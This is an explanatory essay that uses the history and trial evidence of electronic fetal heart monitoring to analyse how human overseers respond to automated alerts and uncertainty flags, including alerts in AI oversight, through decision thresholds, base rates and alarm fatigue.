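# How automated warnings change what human overseers do: fetal heart monitoring and AI alerts

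## Fetal heart monitors and the measures used to describe a warning

Electronic fetal monitoring, also known as cardiotocography, is the continuous recording of a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. It is meant to show staff when the baby is running short of oxygen, in time for them to act. People who supervise AI systems are now in much the same position as those staff. A signal indicates that something may be wrong, most of the time nothing is, and somebody has to decide whether to step in. AI researchers call that person the overseer. Obstetrics has more than fifty years of experience with overseers, documented in randomised trials, lawsuits and national birth records.

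### What the monitor records and what staff can do

Most monitors use two sensors that rest on the mother's belly. One detects the baby's heartbeat by ultrasound and the other registers contractions. If the signal is poor, staff can attach a small spiral wire to the baby's scalp to detect the heart's electrical activity, and place a catheter in the womb to measure the strength of contractions. Staff must break the waters before placing these internal sensors, and the sensors carry some risk of infection and injury, as Arnold and Gawrys (2020) explain in *Intrapartum Fetal Monitoring*, a review for family doctors. Both types of sensor produce what staff call the trace, a pair of lines that record heart rate and contractions for as long as labour lasts.

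Staff monitor the baby's heart rate as an indirect sign of whether the baby is getting enough oxygen. *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), a guideline from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG), the specialty's US professional body, explains the link. The baby's brain adjusts the heart rate through two opposing sets of nerves, and the oxygen supply affects how it does so. Every contraction briefly reduces the blood flow to the womb, which a healthy baby tolerates well. If the oxygen shortage lasts too long or keeps recurring, acid builds up in the baby's blood. This condition, called acidaemia, raises the risk of brain injury and cerebral palsy. Staff can usually confirm it only after the birth, when they test the pH of blood from the umbilical cord. A lower pH means more acid.

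People who read traces look first at the baseline heart rate, which should be between 110 and 160 beats per minute, and at its variability, the constant small fluctuation around it. A range of 6 to 25 beats per minute is healthy. Brief rises are a good sign. Dips are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on their shape and timing. A gradual dip that mirrors the contraction probably comes from pressure on the baby's head and is harmless. A gradual dip that reaches its lowest point after the contraction peaks suggests that the placenta is not delivering enough oxygen, and an abrupt dip suggests a squeezed umbilical cord.

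Fetal heart traces leave a lot of room for error. A baby can show low variability because it is asleep or because its mother has had certain drugs. The external sensor sometimes follows the mother's pulse instead of the baby's, in roughly 8% of cases during the pushing stage according to ACOG. In *Association of Intrapartum Cardiotocography Findings with Umbilical Arterial Blood Gas Parameters*, Çetinkaya Demir and Orhaner (2026) emphasize that even a clean trace shows how the baby's heart and circulation respond to stress, and that a baby who is coping well responds too. Arnold and Gawrys report that experts agree on a trace only half the time.

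Since 2008 US hospitals have had a standard scheme with three categories:

- Category I (normal): a normal baseline and moderate variability with no late or abrupt dips, which strongly predicts a normal acid level at that moment.
- Category II (indeterminate): every trace that fits neither of the other two categories.
- Category III (abnormal): no variability together with recurrent late or abrupt dips or a very slow heart rate, or else a smooth wave-like pattern.

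Under 1% of traces are Category III. Most women in labour have a Category II trace at some stage, so monitoring typically leaves it unclear whether the baby is in trouble.

Nurses, midwives and obstetricians all watch the traces. Many US hospitals also show them on screens at a central desk, where staff can follow several labours at once. The main alternative is intermittent auscultation, which means listening to the baby's heart at set intervals with a hand-held device. It requires one nurse for each mother.

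When a trace looks worrying, staff first try simple measures. They can turn the mother on her side to take pressure off her large blood vessels and the cord, give her fluids through a drip, or ask her to push only with every second or third contraction. They can reduce or stop oxytocin, the drug that drives contractions, or give another drug that relaxes the womb. They can also run fluid into the womb to cushion the cord. If none of these helps and the trace is bad enough, they deliver the baby quickly, with forceps or a suction cup if it is low enough and by caesarean if it is not. A worrying trace is the reason for 27.3% of first caesareans in the United States, by ACOG's figures. A false warning does almost no harm if staff only turn the mother on her side, but a great deal if it leads to surgery.

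### How the monitor spread

Hon in the United States, Caldeyro-Barcia in Uruguay and Hammacher in Germany independently did the foundational work on fetal heart monitoring in the late 1950s and early 1960s, according to the review *Electrohysterography for Uterine Contractility Monitoring*. Hon recorded a baby's heart signal from the mother's abdomen in 1957 and described a monitor for clinical use in 1960. In *The Impact of Technology Assessment and Medical Malpractice*, Thacker (1989) retells the story that Hon made the first scalp electrode in a home workshop and went to a delivery room at three in the morning to test it.

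Fetal heart monitors spread very quickly. US hospitals had about 1,000 systems by 1972. In a 1976 survey, 278 of 279 hospital programmes that trained obstetricians used monitoring, and 77% of physicians surveyed that year thought every labour should have it. Thacker attributes the speed partly to convenience. The machine was easy to learn, changed little in how doctors worked, and replaced a method that depended on the nurses' skill. Newly qualified obstetricians had little practice in listening to the heart at intervals and were uncomfortable relying on it. Most randomised trials came after hospitals were already using the machines, which Thacker describes as normal for medical technology other than drugs.

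By 1980, staff were monitoring 47.7% of US births. The share rose from 73% in 1990 to 86% in 2004, according to birth-certificate data summarised in NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. People today, including ACOG, usually quote "nearly 90%". That figure comes from *Electronic fetal heart rate monitoring* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2011), which found monitoring in 89% of single-baby pregnancies in 2004. The number is therefore two decades old, but ACOG still ranks monitoring as the most common obstetric procedure in the country. British practice is more selective. National guidelines there recommend continuous monitoring for certain women, who make up about 60% of all women in labour, according to an estimate in *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the protocol for a trial of alert software known as INFANT.

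### AI alerts and uncertainty flags

The original monitor only drew the lines, and people had to interpret them. Devoe (2025), in *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, calls this the first of three stages. In the second, which some maternity units have reached, software analyses the trace and issues alerts. In the third, still to come, software would also use the mother's medical history and the progress of the labour to produce a running estimate of risk.

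An alert, in this general sense, is an automated signal to the overseer that something may be wrong. It can concern a patient, as when hospital software warns that someone on a ward is getting worse, or an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they judge that a risk requires it. The tools it lists include an automated warning that key measures have gone out of bounds.

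An uncertainty flag signals that a system cannot give an answer or has low confidence in it. For example, software that reads head scans might mark one as too unclear to classify. The flag does not mean that the patient is bleeding, but it gives the radiologist a reason to examine the scan personally. Gaube and colleagues suggest that communicating uncertainty may be a precondition for effective oversight. One form of oversight they describe is handover, where a person takes control once the AI reaches the limit of its competence. In the delivery room, the closest equivalent to an uncertainty flag is a Category II trace. An expert panel defined the normal and abnormal categories, and Category II covers every trace that fits neither. The match is loose because no machine has calculated its own confidence.

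In both the delivery room and the AI control room, the signal is noisy, harm is rare, and nothing happens unless a person acts. These similarities affect how people behave, which is enough to make the obstetric record worth studying despite real differences between the two settings.

A nurse reading a raw trace is doing a different job from someone who receives a finished alert and has to decide whether to believe it. Studies of the first-stage monitor are therefore better evidence of how people handle ambiguous information than of how they obey a machine. Fetal physiology also stays the same from year to year, while AI systems can drift as conditions change. Gaube and colleagues list this drift as a new difficulty for oversight, along with the systems' opacity and the ability of some to act on their own over many steps. On the other hand, developers can retrain an AI system that keeps going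 wrong, an option clinicians don't have with a baby. Cord blood also provides a fairly objective check within minutes of the birth, whereas an overseer who halts an AI system may never learn whether it was about to do damage.

### Sensitivity, specificity, base rate and positive predictive value

Four numbers describe how good a warning is. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off an alert. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that correctly set off none. The base rate is how common the condition is among everyone under watch. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it follows from the other three:

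positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Take a deep-learning program for reading traces that ACOG cites. For a cord blood pH below 7.05, which is serious acidaemia, it had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 78%. The base rate can come from INFANT, where Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, recorded a pH that low in 546 of the 28,804 babies with a measurement, or 1.9%. In 10,000 births:

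| | Acidaemia | No acidaemia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 150 | 2,158 | 2,308 |
| No alert | 40 | 7,652 | 7,692 |
| Total | 190 | 9,810 | 10,000 |

Only 150 of the 2,308 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 6.5%. The program is wrong about fewer than a quarter of healthy babies, but there are so many healthy babies that false alerts far outnumber correct ones. The absence of an alert is much more reliable, since 99.5% of babies without one are fine. Even so, the program misses 40 of the 190 babies it is meant to detect.

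If anything, these figures overstate the program's performance. INFANT had no pH result for 38% of babies, and if staff were more likely to test the babies they were worried about, the true base rate is lower. The trial's planners had assumed a base rate of about 1%, at which only 3.5% of alerts would be correct. As Devoe notes, the program also worked from the last 30 minutes before delivery, which is late for a warning. But the figures could also understate its performance, because if staff respond to a bad trace and the baby recovers before birth, the cord blood comes back normal and a useful alert counts as false.

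Human readers do no better. Arnold and Gawrys give them a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 69% for acidaemia, though they seem to use a looser definition. At a Turkish teaching hospital, Çetinkaya Demir and Orhaner followed 162 women who had caesareans because of a worrying trace. Of their babies, 12 (7.4%) had a pH below 7.20, a much milder threshold than 7.05. In the comparison group, whose traces had looked normal throughout, 16 babies were also below 7.20. This is only one hospital, but the result is close to the calculation above.

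Making the rules for reading a trace stricter or looser generally reduces either missed cases of acidaemia or false alarms about healthy babies, but increases the other.

The base rate is also the easiest of the four numbers to overlook, because many studies fix it artificially. Fogelberg, Wagner Bjurström and colleagues (2026), in *An attempt to improve recognition of fetal acidemia*, tested a new scheme for reading traces on 1,092 Swedish births, including 364 chosen because the baby had acidaemia. This is a sensible way to estimate sensitivity and specificity when cases are scarce, but acidaemia is much rarer on a real ward than one birth in three. On a sample with that mix, the same deep-learning program would be right in 64% of its alerts, compared with 6.5% in the table.

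Acidaemia is itself a stand-in for serious harm, and most babies who have it come to no permanent harm. Among all 46,614 babies in INFANT, 13 died and another 39 needed whole-body cooling to limit brain injury. Even if all 52 had acidaemia, they would be less than a tenth of the 546 babies with a pH below 7.05. There were about 11 such deaths or coolings per 10,000 births, compared with 2,308 alerts. Arnold and Gawrys give monitoring a "false-positive rate" of 99% because they count warnings against death and brain damage, which have a very low base rate. Staff in the trial were acting on the traces throughout, so they may have prevented some injuries, but nobody can tell from these numbers how many.

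## What theory predicts an overseer will do with a warning

### The action threshold

An overseer can make two mistakes with an alert. Acting when nothing is wrong wastes effort at best, and in a delivery room it can mean an operation the mother did not need. Let C stand for that cost. Holding back when something is wrong brings a loss, L, which is the harm that acting would have prevented. If the chance of trouble is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and holding back has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is the cheaper choice when

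p > C ÷ (C + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, and it depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If both are equally bad, the overseer should act when trouble is more likely than not. The worse a miss is relative to a needless intervention, the less evidence the overseer should need before acting.

Alerts from the deep-learning program described earlier are correct 6.5% of the time, with about 14 false alerts for each correct one. Acting on every alert is therefore worthwhile only if L is more than about 14 times C. If L is 10 times C, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, which is higher than 6.5%, so the overseer should not act on the alert alone. Over the 10,000 births in the earlier example, acting on every alert would prevent losses of at most 1,500C but add 2,158C in needless actions.

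The break-even point depends heavily on the base rate. At 1%, the figure INFANT's planners assumed, a miss would have to be about 28 times as bad as a needless action for acting on an alert to be worthwhile. If a miss were more than about 190 times as bad, staff should intervene in every labour and could switch the program off, because even babies without an alert have a risk of about 0.5%.

The same calculation applies when one AI system reviews another's work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the overseers were language models, some of which received a detailed record of how another model had done its task. The record made them reject more good work. It was worth providing only if a missed error was about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

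### When a miss costs the overseer more than it costs society

So far C and L have covered the costs to everyone affected, but the overseer may weigh them differently. If a missed case could end in a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing, an overseer might treat L as 30 times C when its true value is 10 times C. The threshold then falls to 1/31, or 3.2%, and the overseer acts on every alert. The result is over-intervention, which is action whose costs or harms outweigh its benefits. A course in probability would not help, because the overseer has read the alert and done the arithmetic correctly. Tripling the overseer's personal cost for a needless action would bring the threshold back to 9.1%.

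Overseers tend to be blamed more for some mistakes than for others because some are easier to see. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives the example of a judge who jails a harmless defendant, where nobody observes how the defendant would have behaved if released. A doctor who orders a needless test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. An unnecessary caesarean is also hard to detect, because a healthy baby looks the same whether or not it needed the operation.

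Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied US judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow its advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have done little for safety. The threshold model predicts this pattern if releasing the wrong person briefly becomes worse for the judge personally.

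### When the alert itself changes the cost of a mistake

In the account above, an alert changes only what the overseer believes. McLaughlin and Spiess add a second effect. In their model a recommendation also becomes the default, and a person who departs from it and turns out to be wrong suffers an additional loss. Call that loss D. After an alert that calls for action, the threshold becomes

C ÷ (C + L + D)

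With L at 10C and D at 20C, the threshold for acting falls to 3.2% after an alert and stays at 9.1% otherwise. A general fear of blame would instead lower it in both situations. Under this model, an overseer who puts the risk at 5% would act after an alert but not without one, even if the alert carried no information.

The extra loss can come from institutions. A doctor who faces a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment did not depart from accepted practice, which is harder after overriding a warning. The extra loss can also come from psychology. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this is enough to produce the effect if people compare their results with what the recommendation would have given them. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, D equals L. With L at 10C, the threshold after an alert is then 4.8%, and the overseer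 acts on every alert even without the threat of a lawsuit.

The model predicts that people will follow recommendations too often and make too little use of their own knowledge. This distortion is greatest when the evidence is noisy and disappears when the overseer is certain. In some settings, any recommendation does more harm than good. The fetal program would be one such setting for an overseer with the costs just given. With no alerts and no other evidence, this overseer never acts and misses 190 cases, at a cost of 1,900C. With alerts, the needless actions and the 40 remaining misses cost 2,558C.

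An alert signals a danger without naming a remedy. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that people supply the remedy themselves, as when a doctor takes a high risk score as advice to order a test. They suggest giving recommendations that people follow too readily less often, so the best threshold for sounding an alert differs from the threshold at which the machine itself should act. They concede that following recommendations more closely can improve decisions if the overseer initially misjudged how much each kind of error matters, for example by caring too little about missed dangers.

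Kentucky provides a test of whether recommendations do more than inform. Judges there could already see an algorithm's risk score for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for anyone with a low or moderate score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. This is smaller than the raw increase because it adjusts for the policy's other requirement, that judges consider the scores, which they had been doing in only about 80% of cases. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people on minor charges with no risk factors, for whom the score gave judges no new information.

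Albright suggests that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed the recommendation. The data fit that explanation but do not measure blame, and some judges may have taken the recommendation as an instruction. On Albright's account, the recommendation made judges more willing to choose the riskier option, so the same mechanism could make an overseer less likely to intervene when a system reports that all is well.

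### Compliance, reliance and false alarms

One can also argue for the opposite prediction, that frequent false alerts teach people to ignore them. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, proposed that trust in a warning system has two separate parts, compliance (acting when the alert sounds) and reliance (holding back from checking or acting while it is silent). Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* develops the distinction and groups the influences on each response into features of the task, features of the person and what a rational user would do.

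The rational part of an overseer's response to a warning can be calculated. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, treat the overseer and the machine as two imperfect detectors whose evidence the overseer must combine. The overseer should require less evidence from personal observation before acting after an alert, and more after silence. In the fetal program example with L at 10C, a nurse working without the program should act on a sign that is at least 5.2 times as common in babies with acidaemia as in healthy babies. An alert lowers this threshold to 1.4, and the drop is called compliance. Silence raises it to 19, and the rise is called reliance.

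These figures assume that the nurse and the program have independent evidence. In practice both read the same trace, so a nurse who treats the alert as a second opinion counts some of the evidence twice. Meyer and Kuchar warn that this overlap reduces the benefit of combining the two, which is modest even when their evidence is independent. They measure a detector's ability as the difference, in standard deviations, between its average reading when there is trouble and its average reading when there is none. Two independent detectors that each score 1 can reach about 1.3 together at best. Pairing a person who scores 1 with a machine that scores 2 gives 2.06, hardly better than the machine alone.

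False alerts mainly affect compliance, and misses mainly affect reliance. Halving the fetal program's false alerts would raise the share of alerts that are correct from 6.5% to 12.2%, enough to justify acting when L is 10C, but would barely change the risk when the screen is silent. Halving its misses would halve that risk but raise the share of correct alerts to only 7.3%. An overseer who learns from experience should therefore respond less to a system that gives many false alerts, without necessarily watching the trace any more closely.

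That learning can go too far. Even if 6.5% of alerts are correct, there is about a one in four chance that a nurse's first 20 alerts will all be false. Responding also takes attention away from other work, which adds to C. Alarm fatigue, a slower or rarer response after exposure to many alerts, is therefore plausible in theory. But it is not always a mistake. If L is 10C, a nurse is right not to act on the fetal program's alerts alone.

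Both predictions come from the same inequality, so which one holds depends on who bears the consequences of acting or not acting and what the overseer finds out afterwards. Overseers are more likely to intervene needlessly when others can trace a miss to their decision to override the alert, and when a needless intervention has little effect on them and is never discovered. Emergency caesareans fit this description well. Overseers are more likely to ignore alerts when each response takes up their own time, they soon discover that nothing was wrong, and a miss is rarely traced to them. A ward nurse whose monitor beeps every time a sensor slips is closer to this second case. The same nurse could silence dozens of minor alarms in a shift and still call a doctor as soon as one is recorded.

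The effect of a warning also depends on whether the overseer can check it. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found that false alarms did little harm when people inspected products for faults, contrary to much earlier research. The study attributes this to inspectors being able to compare each item with a clearly defined standard. Misses did more harm. In one condition, people overlooked 43.1% of the faults that the software had failed to mark. Experts often disagree about a fetal trace, so an overseer in a delivery room has a less clear standard for judging whether an alert is false.

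### When an uncertainty flag is useful

If an overseer can only act or hold back, an uncertainty flag helps only when it moves their estimate of the chance of trouble across the threshold for acting. Often it will not, and the overseer will learn more about the machine without getting any closer to a decision.

The situation changes if the overseer can get more information before acting. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, analysed a doctor's choice between treating, withholding treatment and ordering a test first. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test only between them.

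Suppose L is 10C and a second test catches 90% of real cases, clears 90% of healthy babies and adds a loss of 0.05C. Testing first is then the best choice for any risk between 1.6% and 45%. For a baby at 6.5% risk, the average loss is 0.94C if staff act at once, 0.65C if they hold back and 0.21C if they test first. But if the test adds 0.5C, the average loss from testing first rises to 0.66C, which is no better than holding back. An uncertainty flag is useful when it directs an informative, low-burden test to the cases that need it. Without such a test or a colleague to consult, an overseer worried about blame may treat the flag as a reason to act. Gaube and colleagues argue that, in AI oversight generally, a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see when to act and have enough control to do so.

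McLaughlin and Spiess show that a "don't know" answer can help even without a further test, if the overseer has information that the machine lacks. The neutral answer removes the default, and with it the extra loss for deviating, so overseers can freely use that information in their own judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that with this third option, some way of giving recommendations always does at least as well as the better of human alone and machine alone. Hiding middling risk scores can even help, though it throws information away.

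The proof assumes that ignoring a "don't know" carries no penalty, which may not be true in a hospital. If the "don't know" goes into the patient's notes and a lawyer can later ask why nobody reacted to it, it works like another alert.

### Do people weigh costs and base rates this way?

Doctors' choices move in the direction the threshold predicts. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of a possible blood clot in the lung. The chance of a clot was always 50%, but the balance of benefit and harm from treatment varied. All 41 chose to treat when the benefit was ten times the harm, 40 when it was three times the harm, and 16 when the two were equal.

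A model that combined calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched the choices better than the exact expected-cost formula, even though the cases included advice on when treatment was justified. The comparison slightly favored the regret model, which used each participant's own ratings. The study also counted the 25 participants who withheld treatment as violating the formula, although the formula favors neither choice when benefit and harm are equal and the chance of disease is 50%. Because this was a small online survey about hypothetical patients, the safest conclusion is that costs shift decisions in the expected direction by an uncertain amount.

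Meyer and Kuchar review decades of experiments in which people adjusted their decisions too little for how common the signal was (its base rate) and for the consequences of mistakes, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta". People also gave too little weight to good warning systems and too much to useless ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment with 60 students. Those who were poor at spotting defects adjusted to an accurate warning system only about half as much as they should have, even though they had feedback after every decision and 40% of the items were defective. A nurse would find the base rate of serious acidaemia much harder to learn, because seeing ten affected babies would take more than 500 births.

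A small error in an overseer's estimate of the base rate can change the prediction. An overseer who thinks that 3% of babies have serious acidaemia, when the true figure is 1.9%, would judge an alert from the fetal program to be correct 10% of the time. With L at 10C, that is over the threshold, so this overseer acts on every alert even without fear of blame. An observer on the ward could not tell this overseer from a colleague who knows the base rate and acts on every alert for fear of being sued. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the overseer's liability while keeping the alerts the same, or correct the overseer's beliefs without changing liability.

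## Continuous monitoring compared with listening at intervals: trials and population records

The best evidence on how the monitor changed what staff do comes from trials that randomly assigned women to continuous monitoring or to a nurse or midwife who listened to the baby's heart at intervals. *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 12 such trials with about 33,700 women. All but one of the trials date from the 1970s to the early 1990s. A thirteenth trial compared continuous with occasional use of the monitor. No trial compared monitoring with leaving the baby's heart unchecked.

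### The pooled results

| Outcome | Continuous monitoring | Listening at intervals | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean | 516 of 9,548 | 337 of 9,313 | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) |
| Forceps or suction birth | 1,195 of 9,426 | 941 of 9,189 | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) |
| Seizures in the newborn | 24 of 16,304 | 48 of 16,082 | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) |
| Death during or soon after labour | 50 of 16,849 | 57 of 16,664 | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.23) |
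| Cerebral palsy | 28 of 6,609 | 17 of 6,643 | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) |

A risk ratio is the risk with monitoring divided by the risk with listening, so 1.63 means 63% more caesareans. The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For deaths and cerebral palsy, it includes 1, so the trials are compatible with some benefit, no effect or some harm.

Monitoring therefore led to more operations and fewer seizures, but was not shown to affect the two outcomes that hospitals bought the machines to prevent. Alfirevic and colleagues rate the evidence on seizures as moderate in quality and the evidence on the other four outcomes as low. Among other criticisms, they note that staff in every trial knew which group a woman was in. This is a less serious flaw here than in a drug trial, because a monitor can only help by changing what staff know and do. It is still a problem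 for outcomes that someone has to judge, such as whether a jittery baby is having a seizure.

### How many extra caesareans for each seizure prevented

Alfirevic and colleagues assume that about 3 babies in 1,000 have seizures when staff listen at intervals. If continuous monitoring halves that rate, it prevents seizures in 1.5 babies per 1,000, so staff have to monitor 667 women to prevent seizures in one baby (95% confidence interval 484 to 1,667). The overall caesarean rate in the listening groups was 3.6%. A risk ratio of 1.63 adds 2.3 percentage points to that, or one extra caesarean for every 44 women monitored continuously. Monitoring 667 women to prevent seizures in one baby therefore leads to about 15 extra caesareans.

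Older summaries give different numbers. *How does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring affect labor and delivery outcomes?* (2010), written for family doctors, reports one seizure prevented and 11 extra caesareans among 628 women. It relies on the 2006 version of the Cochrane review, which counted one extra caesarean for every 58 women. By 2017 the caesarean analysis had gained only one trial, with 100 women, but the method of calculation had changed. Adding up all the women in the ten older trials gives caesarean rates of 5.3% with continuous monitoring and 3.5% with listening at intervals, a difference of one in 58. Nearly 70% of those women were in a single Dublin trial, where monitoring hardly affected the caesarean rate. The newer figure uses the risk ratio of 1.63, a weighted average in which Dublin counts for only about 15%, so the other trials have much more influence.

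Neither figure applies to a hospital with a higher caesarean rate. If 15% of women have a caesarean when staff listen at intervals, Alfirevic and colleagues calculate one extra caesarean for every 11 women monitored, or 61 for each seizure prevented. This assumes that the risk ratio stays the same as the starting rate rises, which the old trials cannot establish. The number of women monitored to prevent one seizure also depends on how likely their babies are to have seizures. In a Dallas study of low-risk pregnancies, only 3 of 7,330 babies in the listening group had seizures, a tenth of the Dublin rate. If monitoring halved that risk, it would take about 5,000 monitored women to prevent one seizure.

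Al Wattar, Honess and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of intrapartum fetal surveillance to improve maternal and neonatal outcomes*, pooled 33 trials in a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. If some trials compare A with B and others compare B with C, researchers can estimate how A compares with C. The risk ratio for emergency caesareans with listening, compared with the monitor alone, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.97). This means monitoring raised emergency caesareans by about 20%, far less than Cochrane's 63%.

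Most of that disagreement comes from the indirect evidence. In the trials that compared the two methods directly, Al Wattar and colleagues found a risk ratio of 0.62, equivalent to a 61% increase with monitoring. This direct figure rests on fewer assumptions. Al Wattar and colleagues also count a Swedish trial of 4,044 women as a test of listening, whereas Alfirevic and colleagues describe it as the trial of occasional monitor use. But the direct trials are mostly old and small, so the true increase could well be below 60%. Like the Cochrane review, the network analysis found no difference in deaths or acidaemia.

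If 15% of monitored women have an emergency caesarean, a risk ratio of 0.83 means that about 39 women need to switch to listening at intervals to avoid one. At the 5.4% rate among monitored women in the Cochrane trials, the number is about 109. *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* (Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) cites the network analysis but gives a range of 2 to 6, which is too low. Those figures match 1 ÷ (1 − 0.57) and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.83), which treat a relative reduction as an absolute one and would be correct only if every monitored woman had a caesarean. The 0.57 also refers only to caesareans for suspected fetal distress.

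### The same monitor in different hospitals

Besides supplying information, a monitor keeps the mother from moving freely and draws attention away from her, and either effect could make labour go worse. A trial in Denver by Haverkamp and colleagues (1976) came close to separating the effect of the information from the effects of the equipment. All 483 women, who had high-risk pregnancies, had a monitor attached. For half of them, the bedside display was off, a covered monitor in the hallway recorded the trace, and nurses listened to the fetal heart at intervals. Staff performed caesareans on 16.5% of the women whose trace they could see and 6.6% of the others, and the babies did about equally well in both groups.

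Both groups wore the sensors, so the equipment itself probably does not explain the gap. The nurses' attention may still have differed, because listening requires someone at the bedside. But the reasons for surgery also suggest that the trace contributed to the gap. In the head-to-head trials that Al Wattar and colleagues pooled, caesareans for suspected fetal distress were more than three times as common with the monitor as with listening, a much larger difference than for caesareans overall.

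Other hospitals reacted differently. The table uses the counts from six trials in the Cochrane review and gives the percentage for the monitored group first, then the listening group.

| Trial | Caesarean | Forceps or suction | Either operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver 1976 | 16.5 / 6.6 | 24.8 / 32.4 | 41.3 / 39.0 |
| Sheffield 1978 | 9.5 / 4.4 | 28.1 / 31.1 | 37.5 / 35.5 |
| Denver 1979 | 14.6 / 5.6 | 25.7 / 23.4 | 40.3 / 29.0 |
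| Dublin 1985 | 2.4 / 2.2 | 8.2 / 6.3 | 10.6 / 8.5 |
| Pakistan 1989 | 35.0 / 12.0 | 38.0 / 27.0 | 73.0 / 39.0 |
| Athens 1993 | 9.5 / 8.7 | 13.9 / 9.1 | 23.5 / 17.7 |

The monitor sharply raised the caesarean rate in Denver but barely changed it in Dublin or Athens, where staff responded to the monitor mainly with forceps and suction cups. In the first Denver trial and in Sheffield, staff used those instruments slightly less with the monitor and did more caesareans, so the share of women who had any operation rose by only about two percentage points. Perhaps staff there acted earlier in labour, when the baby was still too high for forceps. The last column could count a woman twice if forceps failed and she then had a caesarean, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

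The mothers' level of risk does not explain the variation. Alfirevic and colleagues found almost the same relative increase in caesareans among low-risk and high-risk women, which is somewhat at odds with guidelines that reserve listening at intervals for low-risk labours. ACOG, for example, accepts listening at intervals for women whose babies are at low risk of acidaemia and who are not receiving oxytocin. Individual nursing does not explain the variation either, because women in the Dublin, Athens and second Denver trials all received it.

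Local habits about surgery are a more likely explanation. The Dublin hospital had an overall caesarean rate of 2.3%, and according to the 2010 summary for family doctors, trials with higher caesarean rates tended to show larger increases. Staff who regard a caesarean as a last resort have a higher threshold for acting, so the same trace leads to fewer caesareans. This explanation fits, but nobody assigned hospitals to different attitudes, and a Seattle trial in very premature labours is an exception, with a caesarean rate of about 15% in both groups.

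Chance also accounts for some of the spread. The first Denver trial's risk ratio of 2.49 has an interval from 1.43 to 4.32. Alfirevic and colleagues also suspect that some small trials are missing from the record, and if those showed little effect, the pooled increase is too high. Of the trials that compared monitoring with listening, they rate only Dublin and a 1976 trial in Melbourne as high quality. Together these two give a risk ratio of 1.27 for caesareans, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.83, and 1.26 for forceps and suction births, with a narrower interval from 1.13 to 1.42. The claim that monitoring leads to more operations is therefore better supported than any particular figure for caesareans.

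The second Denver trial (1979) added a confirming test, in which staff could measure the acidity of a drop of blood from the baby's scalp. *Fetal heart rate monitoring and the cesarean delivery rate* (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2012) describes how Haverkamp and colleagues divided 690 high-risk women into three groups. The caesarean rate was 6% with listening, 18% with the monitor alone, and 11% with the monitor and the optional blood test. One would expect this pattern if the test let staff dismiss some false warnings, but the 11% did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. The babies' outcomes were similar in all three groups.

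Later evidence has not confirmed the benefit. Alfirevic and colleagues found no clear sign that access to scalp blood tests limited the rise in caesareans. In Pakistan, caesareans nearly tripled even though staff could use the test on monitored babies. Al Wattar and colleagues estimate that adding the test to the monitor raised emergency caesareans by 17%, with an interval from a 1% reduction to a 40% increase. Comparisons across trials also reflect other differences between hospitals, so the Denver trial isolates the test's effect better, but it was too small to settle the question.

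Even a short period of monitoring appears to make staff more likely to monitor continuously afterwards. Many hospitals record a trace for a few minutes when a woman arrives in labour. *Revisiting the Value of Admission Cardiotocography in Term Pregnancies* pools five trials of this practice in 16,341 low-risk women. Staff went on to use continuous monitoring for 57.3% of the women who had an admission trace and 46.7% of those who did not, though the size of this effect varied a great deal between the trials. The effect on caesareans was small and uncertain (risk ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.37), and the babies did no better.

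### Whether monitoring saves lives

One trial, in Athens, found that fewer babies died with continuous monitoring than with listening at intervals. Among the 1,428 women studied by Vintzileos and colleagues (1993), two babies died in the monitored group and nine in the listening group (risk ratio 0.20, confidence interval 0.04 to 0.94).

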